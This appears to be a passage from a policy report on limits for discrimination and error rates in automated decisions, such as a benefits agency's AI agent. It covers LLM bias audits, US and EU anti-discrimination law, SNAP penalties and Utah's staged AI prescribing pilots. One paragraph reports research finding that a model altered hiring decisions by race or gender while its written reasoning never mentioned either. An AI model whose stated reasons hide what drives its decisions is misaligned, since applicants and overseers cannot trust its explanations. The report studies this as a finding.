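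The results for credit point the other way. Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, built 8,373 pairs from real mortgage applications that American lenders had refused. Both versions in a pair had the same income, loan and debts, but one kept the original neighbourhood, with a large Black, Hispanic or Asian population, and the other had a mostly White neighbourhood of similar relative income in the same metropolitan area. Three of the four small open models tested refused the minority-neighbourhood version significantly more often. The largest gap was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7% of applications, against 34.0% of the matched versions, an impact ratio of 0.69 in approvals.

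This is the same Llama model that favoured Black candidates for interviews. The two tests differ in the task and in how they signal race, so they don't contradict each other. But finding no discrimination in one use is poor evidence about another.

The fourth model, Mistral-7B, refused both versions at almost the same rate, so it would have passed a limit on differences in approval rates. But when it refused both versions of an application from Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, it gave "Other", a reason an applicant can do little with, for 51.3% of the originals and only 7.7% of the matched versions. The gaps in this study may be larger than a lender would see in practice, because the prompts stated each neighbourhood's minority share and left out credit scores.

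Changing the prompt wording also changed the results, but did not reliably improve them. When Agarwal and colleagues told the models to ignore the neighbourhood's make-up, Llama-3.1-8B's average gap fell from 12.0 points to 5.6, but Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 4.1 to 4.6. A general instruction to be fair and comply with lending law raised Qwen's gap to 6.8. The prompts didn't use the format these models were trained on, which may have weakened the instructions.

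Larger models have shown the same fragility. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found that anti-bias instructions nearly eliminated race and gender gaps in simple hiring tests. The gaps returned when the prompts included realistic details, such as a company's name and culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10%. They favoured Black and female candidates and reached 12 points in interview rates. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the candidate's race or gender changed, but its written reasoning never mentioned either. In models whose inner workings the researchers could access, neutralising the internal signals for race and gender reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points and worked much better than instructions.

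Newer evidence is more reassuring. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of their 36 planned group comparisons showed a significant difference after they corrected for the number of tests. Rewording the hiring instructions made no detectable difference. When the models ranked candidates, being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places, at least as much as any group effect they measured. But names were the only signal of race and gender, and the tests could not rule out small penalties in the lending and triage rankings.

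The tests closest to the agency's work are on aid and benefits. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) had 14 models assess 600 requests for help with rent, medical bills or education. Models rated Black, Hispanic and Asian claimants slightly higher than White ones when they saw one request at a time, but placed Asian claimants slightly lower when ranking requests side by side. When dividing 10,000 dollars among requests that differed only in the name, nearly all the models gave everyone the same amount, and the average racial gap was 36 dollars. The gap rose to 121 dollars when the requests also differed in other ways, which made the test harder to recognise. So a model that passes an obvious test may still treat people differently in ordinary use.

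The reason for a request mattered far more than race. People who had lost income through no fault of their own got 469 dollars more than people who had, for example, quit a job. A benefits agency should probably worry about such a gap even if its comparisons by race look fine, since many benefits don't depend on whether applicants are to blame for their situation.

Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, asked two models whether a user qualified for particular American benefits and supplied all the relevant facts. They placed a real, unrelated conversation between a person and a chatbot before each question. Both models were less likely to tell women and non-binary people than men that they were eligible, although the rules did not depend on gender. Some users may have mentioned their gender, but others may have revealed it only by how they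 wrote, which removing names from the file would not hide.

An agency therefore can't rely on a provider's general claim that its model is unbiased. It has to test its own agent on its own kind of application, with the prompts it uses, and repeat the test whenever the model or the prompts change.

### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

Instead of setting a fixed number, a limit can require the deployer to look for a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another way of deciding that serves the same purpose equally well with a smaller gap between groups. The idea comes from American discrimination law. As *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) explains, an employer that shows a business need for a practice can still lose if the claimant proves that such an alternative exists.

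Alternatives often exist, because many models can have about the same overall accuracy but make mistakes on different people. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025) connects this with what machine-learning researchers call the Rashomon effect. It also quotes a complaint against the insurer State Farm on whether an equally valid way of processing claims would reduce the discriminatory impact.

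For an agent, the search can include different prompts, underlying models and rules for passing cases to staff, as well as retraining. Agarwal and colleagues in effect ran a small search of this kind when they tested four prompts. One prompt was better for Llama-3.1-8B, at least on the gap in refusals, but slightly worse for Qwen.

"Equally well" is harder to define. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* uses a strict definition: an alternative must be at least as accurate for each group and at least as fair, and better on at least one of these counts. Suppose a new version of the agency's agent cut Group B's wrongful denials from 210 to 120 but raised Group A's from 230 to 235, with everything else the same. It would make 85 fewer mistakes but would not qualify, because it is less accurate for Group A. Few people would think it reasonable for the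 agency to reject the new version on that ground. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, argue that no purely quantitative definition is adequate and that the law has to rely on a standard of reasonableness.

Sceptics also object that a search might never end, since another attempt could always find something better. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) treats this as a stopping problem, in which a firm keeps training models only while the expected reduction in disparity justifies the effort. The agency could decide in advance to stop when another round would probably prevent fewer than five wrongful denials a month. This reintroduces a numerical threshold, but it limits the search effort without defining how much disparity is acceptable.

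The main weakness of a duty to search is that the deployer and provider control the search. The straightforward methods need the trained model or much of its training data, and outsiders usually have neither. The duty is therefore only as effective as the records the deployer must keep of what it tried.

### The case for and against a single number

A single number that is the same for everyone is easy to check and lets the public compare agencies. It also prevents a deployer from choosing a measure after seeing how its agent performs, a serious risk given the impossibility results. The invented agency could truthfully advertise an impact ratio of 0.86, or accuracy of 89% for Group B and 96% for Group A, a ratio of 0.92. People who saw only these figures would not know that the agent refuses 15% of eligible people in Group B.

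But a numerical limit set on the wrong measure can do harm. Under the four-fifths rule, the agency's agent could wrongly refuse another 80 eligible people in Group B every month and still pass, with a ratio of exactly 0.80. The agency could also reach a perfect ratio of 1.0 by approving 200 ineligible people in Group B, without approving anyone it had wrongly refused.

The US Justice Department raised a related objection in June 2026, when it announced its conclusion that the federal employment regulator's guidelines on disparate impact were unconstitutional because they pressured employers to discriminate by race. The opinion, from the department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026), names the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. It is the executive branch's view and not a court ruling, but the practical worry is reasonable, because an employer that faces liability for unequal hiring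 rates can protect itself by hiring to a quota.

The worry applies much less to a limit on wrongful denials, because the most direct way to meet that limit is to stop refusing people who qualify. An agency could still apply a more lenient cut-off to one group, so the limit should come with a rule that the same evidence leads to the same decision whoever submits it.

A single limit also can't keep error rates both low and similar across groups. The agency's 7% cap on each group's wrong-denial rate limits errors for everyone, but it would allow 1% for Group A and 6.9% for Group B. A limit on the gap alone would allow 30% for both. Ratios of error rates are misleading when mistakes are rare, since 0.8% is four times 0.2% but the difference is only six people in a thousand. It seems best for the agency to keep the 7% cap, add a limit of two percentage points on the gap, and treat a low impact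 ratio as a reason to investigate. The impact ratio can be calculated immediately from all decisions, while the error rates can be calculated only after someone has re-examined the files.

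## What do anti-discrimination rules require of automated decisions, and what have they achieved?

Anti-discrimination law rarely specifies how large a gap between groups is too large. Usually someone has to show that a gap exists, and the organisation then has to justify it.

### Intent, effect and justification

In American law, disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a characteristic such as race or sex. Disparate impact means applying a neutral rule that puts one group at a disadvantage, whatever the organisation intended. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The employer required a high school education or a pass in a general intelligence test. Both requirements excluded Black workers disproportionately, and neither was significantly related to job performance.

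A disparate-impact case under Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, has three steps, as the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) explains:

- The claimant shows that a particular practice causes the gap.
- The employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
- The claimant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt a less discriminatory alternative.

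EU law similarly distinguishes between direct and indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic, and organisations can justify it only in narrow circumstances. Indirect discrimination means that an apparently neutral practice puts a group at a particular disadvantage. The organisation must then show that the practice is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim.

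The EU's directives don't say how large the disadvantage must be. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the Court of Justice considered a British rule that protected most workers against unfair dismissal only after two years in a job. About 77% of men and 69% of women met that condition, a ratio of 0.89. The Court said this gap did not appear large enough, but that a smaller gap could count if it persisted for a long time.

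Suppose the invented agency's agent refuses so many eligible people in Group B because it misreads payslips from abroad. Nobody meant to harm these applicants, so a claim based on intent would probably fail. EU law on racial and ethnic discrimination covers social protection as well as jobs, so the agency might have to show that reading payslips this way was necessary. That would be hard to show if its own staff could read the payslips correctly.

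### The four-fifths rule

In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal bodies adopted guidelines on how employers select staff. The text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010) includes the four-fifths rule, under which the agencies generally treat an impact ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact.

Passing the test did not guarantee protection from liability. A smaller gap could still count against an employer if it was significant both statistically and in practical terms, and a larger one might not if it involved only a few people. The EEOC's *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines*, a set of questions and answers from the agencies, describes the figure as a rule of thumb for finding serious discrepancies, not a legal definition.

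An employer that failed the test also did not have to hire more people from the disadvantaged group. It could keep its procedure by validating it, for example by showing that people with higher scores did better in the job. Résumé-screening software is difficult to validate because employers face the same selective labels problem as lenders.

On 8 December 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to rescind the Uniform Guidelines, including the four-fifths rule, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*. Employers remain liable for disparate impact under Title VII, so an American employer can still lose a case over a hiring tool that produces unequal results. But the EEOC will no longer offer a figure for when a gap in selection rates deserves attention.

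### New York City's published ratios

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, comes close to setting a numerical limit. Employers that use automated tools for hiring or promotion must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and notify candidates, as DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two.

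Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.40 and legally keep using the tool under that law. But a rejected candidate might use the figure in a lawsuit under another law, which gives employers a reason to conclude that Local Law 144 doesn't apply to them. The city's rules make this fairly easy, because they cover a tool only if its output is the sole criterion, outweighs every other criterion or overrides a person's conclusion. Outsiders usually can't tell how much weight a recruiter gives to a score.

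For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. The 373 employers without an audit report did not necessarily break the law, since an employer that uses no covered tool has nothing to publish. But a job applicant who finds no report can't tell whether the employer is exempt or ignoring the law.

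The city's enforcement has been weak too. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, called it "ineffective" and criticized failings including poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). State auditors examined 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance that the city's consumer protection department had missed, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The department had found one. It has promised to adopt most of the auditors' recommendations. A 2026 city law also requires a study of how such tools affect employees, according to the New York City Council's *Local Laws of the City of New York for the Year 2026* (2026).

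A published ratio can also mislead. When a tool scores candidates, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, but an employer may interview only the top tenth. Suppose 800 people in Group A and 200 in Group B apply for jobs:

| Candidates | Group A | Group B | Impact ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Above the median | 404 (50.5%) | 96 (48%) | 0.95 |
| In the top tenth | 92 (11.5%) | 8 (4%) | 0.35 |

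The employer would publish 0.95, while people in Group B were about a third as likely to get an interview.

Judging by the findings of Wright and colleagues and the Comptroller, the law has achieved little publication or enforcement. Neither measured whether hiring became fairer.

### Colorado's five-point test

In September 2023, Colorado's insurance regulator proposed a rule that came closer to a real limit. A 2021 state law prohibits insurers from using outside consumer data and algorithms in ways that discriminate unfairly, and the draft rule set out how life insurers should test for this. Insurers rarely know applicants' race, so they would have had to estimate it from names and addresses.

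The draft combined two conditions. If a group's approval rate differed from the rate for White applicants by a statistically significant amount, and by at least five percentage points, the insurer had to test which of its data contributed to the gap. Reaching five points therefore led to more investigation and did not by itself put the insurer in breach. This is quite different from the four-fifths rule, as these examples show (assuming enough applicants for each gap to be significant):

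| Approval rates | Impact ratio | Four-fifths rule | Colorado's draft |
|---|---:|---|---|
| 70% and 60% | 0.86 | Passes | Further tests |
| 98% and 92% | 0.94 | Passes | Further tests |
| 12% and 8% | 0.67 | Fails | No further tests |

The first row shows the invented agency's approval rates. Colorado's test seems better suited to services that approve most people, and the four-fifths rule to jobs that few applicants get.

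Colorado's proposed five-point test was still a draft in late 2025, so insurers did not have to apply it. The binding rules concern governance, such as documenting and overseeing models, and require insurers to have a process for finding unfair discrimination. In October 2025 the regulator extended these rules from life insurance to car and health insurance.

### The American retreat from disparate impact

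Federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing disparate impact, and several have removed it from their rules:

- In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority.
- In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers programmes that receive federal money.
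- In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel told the EEOC that its guidelines were unconstitutional.
- In July 2026 the Education Department dropped its own rule for schools, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). The federal personnel office also removed the 1978 guidelines from its hiring regulations, as NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* reports.
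- In August 2026 the Federal Trade Commission renounced disparate-impact cases. Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports its argument that they exceed its authority and effectively require companies to make decisions based on race.
- In December 2026, besides rescinding the guidelines, the EEOC stopped requiring large companies to report their workers' race, ethnicity and sex each year, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule* (2026).

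The Office of Legal Counsel wants to confine disparate impact liability to practices that suggest intentional discrimination, rather than abolish it. In its view, an employer need only show that a practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose, and tests and background checks are presumed to be job-related. If courts accept that, most hiring software would pass easily, since an employer could say that it saves recruiters' time. Losing the validation standards may then matter more than losing the 80% figure.

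The DOJ opinion does not amend Title VII or end private claims or claims under state law (National Law Review, *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*, 2026). Some states have also added their own rules. Amendments to the Illinois Human Rights Act, in effect since January 2026, prohibit discriminatory uses of AI in employment and require employers to give notice of its use (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026).

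Benefits applicants have fewer other legal options. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court held that private individuals cannot sue to enforce disparate-impact rules under Title VI. The Justice Department's change covers only the programmes it funds. But if the departments that fund benefits made the same change, Title VI would help an applicant refused by a faulty agent only if somebody had intended to discriminate.

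### Colorado's abandoned duty of care

From June 2026, Colorado's 2024 AI act would have required companies to use reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but the legislature replaced it in May. According to Marmor, Serafino and Sisto's *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law* (2026), the state faced pressure from a December 2025 presidential order that singled out the act as excessive regulation, and from a large AI developer's April 2026 lawsuit challenging the act. The Justice Department intervened on the developer's side. Opposition inside Colorado must also have been broad, because the replacement passed the Senate 34–1 and the House 57–6 (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026).

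The new act also drops mandatory risk-management programmes and annual impact assessments. Companies can still be liable under the state's existing anti-discrimination law, with fault divided between provider and deployer according to their responsibility. A contract cannot make one company cover the cost of another's discrimination. But the old duty would have made companies look for discrimination before anyone complained, while existing law mostly relies on someone who has already lost a job or a loan to suspect discrimination and prove it.

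### *Mobley v. Workday*

As federal agencies withdraw, private lawsuits become more important. In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells hiring software. He alleges that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled, according to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026). Workday denies this. Because employers, not Workday, make the hires, it wasn't obvious that anti-discrimination law applied to the company.

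In July 2024 a federal judge let the case proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, meaning that it acted on their behalf. In May 2025 the judge allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim as a group. Sellers (2026) reports in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* that the judge again refused to dismiss claims in June 2026. That month the judge also questioned Workday's argument that the civil rights laws of California, where the company is based, don't apply, according to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*.

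These rulings allow claims to go ahead but don't establish that the software discriminated. If a provider can be liable, applicants would not have to sue each employer separately over the same fault, and the provider would have a reason to test its product across all its customers. The age claim rests on a different statute from Title VII, so the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion doesn't directly affect it.

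### The EU's duties on data and bias

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to use training and testing data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. Providers must also examine the data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. They may use sensitive personal data for this under strict conditions. Deployers have a narrower duty to make sure that any input data they control are relevant and sufficiently representative.

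The Act contains no maximum gap, impact ratio or significance test. A provider could find that its data had too few foreign payslips, add more and document the work, and the agent might still refuse 15% of eligible people in Group B. Whether the provider had done enough would depend on what counts as "appropriate". The applicant's clearest claim would be indirect discrimination, which doesn't depend on the Act. The two sets of rules could complement each other, because the Act requires providers to look for problems that applicants would struggle to find. The Article 10 duties take effect in December 2027 for systems that decide about benefits.

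### Do limits lead to quotas?

Supporters of rules based on effects argue that intent is the wrong thing to look for in software. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, warns in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that AI systems can reject qualified people for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can adequately explain. Burrows thinks the law should ask whether a screening tool measures what the job requires. A numerical limit would add a clear point at which the employer has to answer that question.

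Opponents reply that the pressure to hire to a quota never goes away, because almost every way of hiring affects some group more than another. The Office of Legal Counsel relies heavily on *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven had discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because White candidates had done better and the city feared a disparate-impact lawsuit. The Supreme Court held that discarding the results was itself unlawful discrimination, since the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a lawsuit. Justice Scalia predicted in the case a "war between disparate impact and equal protection" (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026).

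*Ricci* shows that employers face this pressure, but not how often they give in to it. The EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, told NPR that companies had based hiring on race or sex, and that some had paid managers to reach diversity targets. But by this account, the companies did so after publicly committing to diversity in 2020, so their behavior is weak evidence of what a legal limit would cause. Ending the data collection will also make it harder to find out. Kalpana Kotagal, the commissioner who voted against ending it, said that erasing the data would make discrimination "harder to prove".

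The dispute affects how a deployer may choose between two versions of a model. In *Ricci*, the Supreme Court said that employers may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. Comparing two versions before launch seems closer to designing a test than to discarding results people have already earned. The Office of Legal Counsel, however, regards even a race-neutral step as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance. On that view, an American employer would be safer choosing the version that rejects fewer qualified people overall, and recording that as the reason. A limit on errors within each racial group would be harder to defend, because the employer would have to take race into account to meet it.

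## How reliable must a system be before it may decide?

Limits on the gap between groups don't stop a system from treating everyone equally badly. That takes a quality floor.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure for a floor because it can be high even when many denials are wrong. The invented agency's agent gets 94.8% of cases right, yet 440 of its 3,200 denials are wrong (13.75%, or about one in seven). The overall figure is much better because most applicants qualify and the agent approves most of those who do. Accuracy also counts every mistake the same. If all 520 of the agent's mistakes had been approvals of people who didn't qualify, it would still be 94.8% accurate, but nobody entitled to money would have been denied it.

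Accuracy is even less informative when software looks for something rare. Michigan's MiDAS made about 13 false fraud accusations for every true one among the findings the state later reviewed. A system can be accurate overall even if most of its accusations are false. Suppose a fraud detector screens 100,000 claims, 500 of them fraudulent. It catches 375 of the fraudulent claims and wrongly accuses 5% of the honest claimants, or 4,975 people. Then 93% of its accusations are false, but it is right about 94.9% of all claims, compared with 99.5% for software that never accuses anyone.

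A small test would have been enough for Michigan to find the fault. If the findings Michigan reviewed were typical, staff who checked 20 findings before sending any letters would probably have found about 18 or 19 wrong. Even with a sample that small, a limit on the share of accusations that could be wrong would have kept the system from accusing people on its own.

### Four kinds of floor

A floor can be an absolute ceiling on errors, a comparison with the people the system replaces, a minimum for the group it serves worst, or a total in which worse mistakes count for more. The same agent can pass some of these and fail others. In this table, the agency's caseworkers used to refuse 5% of eligible applicants, and a wrongful denial counts for five points and a wrongful approval for one:

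| Floor | Example | The agent's result |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute ceiling | Refuse no more than 7% of eligible people | 6.1%: passes |
| No worse than people | Refuse no more than the caseworkers' 5% | 6.1%: fails |
| Worst-served group | Refuse no more than 7% in any group | 15% in Group B: fails |
| Weighted by harm | No more than 2,500 points a month | 2,280 points: passes |

An absolute ceiling on wrongful refusals is the easiest to check, but it doesn't account for how applicants would fare without the agent. If caseworkers used to refuse 12% of eligible people, a 7% ceiling would exclude an agent that refused 8%, leaving applicants worse off than they would be with the agent. If caseworkers refused 5%, the same ceiling would allow an agent that did worse than they had.

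Comparing the agent with the staff solves that problem, but few organisations know how often their staff are wrong. The comparison can also preserve bad work, since an agent that replaces careless caseworkers can meet the standard while making as many mistakes as they did.

Utah has tried something close to this comparison. The state let a company called Doctronic test software that renews existing prescriptions, at first with a physician checking every renewal. According to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians accepted 91% of the renewals the software recommended in the first five months. A second physician reviewed the rest, and at least one of the two accepted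 the renewal in 97% of cases. The 97% figure is biased in the software's favor because no second physician rechecked the renewals that the first had accepted. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, although the state has started an independent review.

The American College of Physicians objects that agreement rates alone don't establish that the tool is safe to use independently. That seems right, because two physicians can make the same mistake, as can two caseworkers who misread foreign payslips. High agreement shows that an agent decides much as the staff do, so someone still has to measure how often the staff are right.

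A minimum standard for the worst-served group would catch the agency's main problem, but when there are many groups, some can fail by chance. If an agency checks 20 groups of 100 eligible people each, and the true wrong-denial rate is 5% in every group, there is about a 94% chance that at least one group will show a rate above 7%. The agency would do better to check fewer, larger groups, or to retest a group before acting on a bad result.

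The same kind of minimum can apply to each type of case. Utah first planned to let Doctronic's software move to lighter review after 250 prescriptions in total. The state now requires 250 in each group of medications, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The original list had 191 drugs, so 250 prescriptions in total would have averaged little more than one per drug. The benefits agency could let its agent decide claims with domestic payslips while caseworkers continue to decide claims with foreign ones.

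Weighting errors by harm accounts for how much worse some mistakes are than others. Suppose a new version of the agent made 300 wrongful denials and 400 wrongful approvals. It would be less accurate, at 93%, but its harm score would fall from 2,280 points to 1,900. The new version is better only if a wrongful denial is at least 2.3 times as bad as a wrongful approval, and the agency's finance director and its applicants may well disagree on whether it is. A total can also hide one disaster among many small improvements. Doctronic has instead graded individual disagreements on a published scale of medical risk. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that none of the early cases rated above "minor-to-moderate risk".

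It seems best for the agency to set a ceiling for each group and each main type of case, and to require the agent to do no worse than the staff. It could then use weights to choose between versions that pass both tests.

### What happens when money depends on an error rate

SNAP, the American food-aid programme, has a minimum standard for payment accuracy, with a large penalty for missing it. Bauer and Schanzenbach (2026) explain how it works in *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program’s existence to chance*. Each state re-examines a random sample of households that receive benefits, and federal reviewers recheck about a third of those cases. In fiscal year 2026, a mistake counts if the payment was more than $58 too high or too low. The payment error rate is the sum of these overpayments and underpayments divided by the total benefits paid.

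SNAP payment errors totaled $10.1 billion in fiscal year 2025, according to the US Department of Agriculture (USDA, 2026). The national error rate was 10.62%, down from 10.93% the year before (USDA, 2025). Overpayments accounted for 9.28 percentage points of the 2025 rate and underpayments for 1.33, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift’s Harm to Low-Income Families*.

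From October 2027, a state's error rate will determine how much of the cost of benefits it has to pay:

| Payment error rate | State's share of benefit costs |
|---|---:|
| Below 6% | 0% |
| 6% to 7.99% | 5% |
| 8% to 9.99% | 10% |
| 10% or more | 15% |

On the 2025 figures, six states would pay 5%, 16 would pay 10% and 13 would pay 15%. States together could owe up to $11 billion a year, according to *SNAP's New Cost Share Requirement Is a Blunt but Necessary Tool*, from the American think tank AEI. Supporters say states have had too little reason to be careful with money that came entirely from the federal government. In *States Are Working to Reduce SNAP Payment Errors*, Turman (2026) argues that Congress should not use the farm bill to let high-error states keep passing the cost of improper payments to federal taxpayers.

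Bauer and Schanzenbach object that the samples are too small for bands this narrow. In 2023, federal reviewers checked between 155 and 428 cases per state. The typical 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates compatible with the sample, was about 4.4 percentage points wide, while the middle bands are two points wide. Illinois had a rate of 9.91% that year. A new sample would have had a 51% chance of putting the state in the 10% band and a 46% chance of putting it in the 15% band.

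Larger samples would address the objection without losing the incentive, because they would keep the penalty and reduce the role of luck. Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many reviews. Bauer and Schanzenbach estimate that the reviews now cost about $100 million a year, so the extra precision might cost another $300 million, which is a lot for paperwork but less than 3% of $11 billion.

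The penalty also has an exception that lets states with an error rate of about 13.3% or more in 2025 or 2026 delay paying. OPB's *How a high error rate in SNAP food aid could impact Oregon* (2026) reports that Alaska, with a rate of over 23%, benefits from this. A state at 13% could therefore save money for a while by making slightly more mistakes. Any deployer that sets a minimum quality level should check that no one can gain by performing worse.

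The main rate leaves out wrongful refusals, which count towards a separate case and procedural error rate. That rate was 43.81% nationally in fiscal year 2024, according to the anti-hunger advocacy group FRAC (2026). It also includes procedural faults such as a defective notice, so it doesn't show that 44% of the people refused were eligible. FRAC's complaint about incentives is fair. Congress abolished performance bonuses in 2018, so states now face penalties for payment errors but get no reward for reaching people who qualify.

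It is harder to establish whether states are already turning away eligible households. The number of households receiving SNAP fell by 9.9% between June 2025 and April 2026. *State Incentives and Caseload Responses to SNAP Cost Sharing* (Corinth, 2026) describes the concern that the new penalty caused much of this fall. The same law also tightened work requirements, so the fall has at least one other explanation.

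An older SNAP penalty, still in force, handles uncertainty better. A state pays only if the lower end of the confidence interval for its error rate is above 105% of the national rate for two years running. This gives the state the benefit of the doubt, which is reasonable for a fine. But an agent seeking permission to make decisions about people should have to show that even the upper end of its interval is below the ceiling. Otherwise, applicants bear the risk that the test was too small to reveal a high error rate.

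### What the EU means by "appropriate" accuracy

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have "appropriate" accuracy and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Providers must state the accuracy and the metrics in the instructions for use. Under Article 9, they must also test a system before selling it, against metrics and thresholds that they chose themselves beforehand.

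The delayed European technical standards may not narrow that choice much. If they deal mainly with procedure, as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect, a provider could follow them and still choose an overall accuracy of 94%.

A stated accuracy may also mean something different for each deployer. Suppose another agency used the same agent, with the same error rates, but 90% of its applicants were eligible instead of 72%. Accuracy would be about the same, at 94.2%, but 36% of the denials would be wrong. Deployers therefore need to test a product on their own past cases, and they can write their own limit on wrongful denials into the purchase contract.

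### Consistency, calibration and drift

A test that runs an agent once on each file can't show whether the agent would make the same decision again. Language models usually generate each word partly at random, and an agent generates many words before reaching a decision. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of getting a file right on each run. If the runs are independent, it has only a 43% chance of getting the file right eight times in a row (0.9⁸).

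In practice, repeated runs on one file are often not independent, because whatever confused the agent the first time is still in the file. Two agents can both be 90% accurate and behave very differently:

- The first has a 90% chance of getting any file right on each run.
- The second always gets the same 90% of files right and always gets the other 10% wrong.

The first agent is unfair because identical applications get different answers, but someone it wrongly refuses can apply again with a good chance of success. The second is perfectly consistent, so anyone it wrongly refuses will be refused every time they apply. However, engineers can probably find and fix its fault more easily.

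Consistency is easy to test because nobody has to know the right answer. The agency could run each file three times and give it to a caseworker whenever the results differed. With the first agent, caseworkers would get 27% of the files, and the agent would decide only one file in 1,000 wrongly on all three runs. With the second agent, caseworkers would get no files, and 10% of the decisions would still be wrong. A consistency requirement is therefore a useful addition to a limit on errors, but can't replace it.

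An agent is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If it assigns 90% confidence to each of 1,000 decisions, about 900 of them should be correct. Calibration matters when the agency uses confidence to choose which cases a person reviews. Suppose a well-calibrated agent assigns 97% confidence to 2,400 denials and 54% to another 800. The first group would contain about 72 mistakes and the second about 368. If staff reviewed only the second group, a quarter of the denials, they would see about 84% of the mistakes.

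But an agent can be calibrated without helping staff find its mistakes. If it reported 86% confidence in every denial, that figure would be almost exactly right on average, but staff couldn't tell which denials were more likely to be wrong. A minimum standard should therefore also specify how many of the mistakes must fall among the low-confidence cases.

Performance can also decline after a system passes its tests, which engineers call drift. Suppose a large payroll company changes its payslip layout. The change affects 5% of the agency's eligible applicants, and the agent wrongly refuses half of them. The overall wrong-denial rate would rise from 6.1% to 8.3%, above the 7% limit, even though the software had not changed. A new benefit rule or an update to the underlying model could have the same effect. The agency can repeat the tests for changes it knows about in advance, but it would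 notice the new payslips only by continuing to re-examine decisions.

### Permission earned in stages

Instead of relying on one test before launch, a regulator can extend a system's authority step by step. Utah is doing this with an AI system from Nolla Health that prescribes acne treatments to adults. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages in the pilot, which runs until 5 October 2027:

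- For the first 100 patients, a physician reviews and approves every prescription before the patient gets it.
- In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them afterwards, every day.
- In the third stage, physicians review a sample every week.

The system can choose only from approved skin treatments, and it doesn't cover severe acne. Nolla says clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in real cases.

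The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes stricter conditions for pilots like this one. Two physicians must independently approve every prescription in the first stage. To advance, the system needs at least 95% agreement with physicians and no missed "hard stops" over hundreds of cases. Hard stops are rules that block treatment, for example if the patient is pregnant or under 18. The later checks are also less frequent in this account, with weekly reviews in the second stage and monthly audits of at least 10% of cases in the third. The two descriptions differ on important details, such as how many physicians check a prescription, but in both, every prescription is reviewed at first and only a sample is reviewed by the end.

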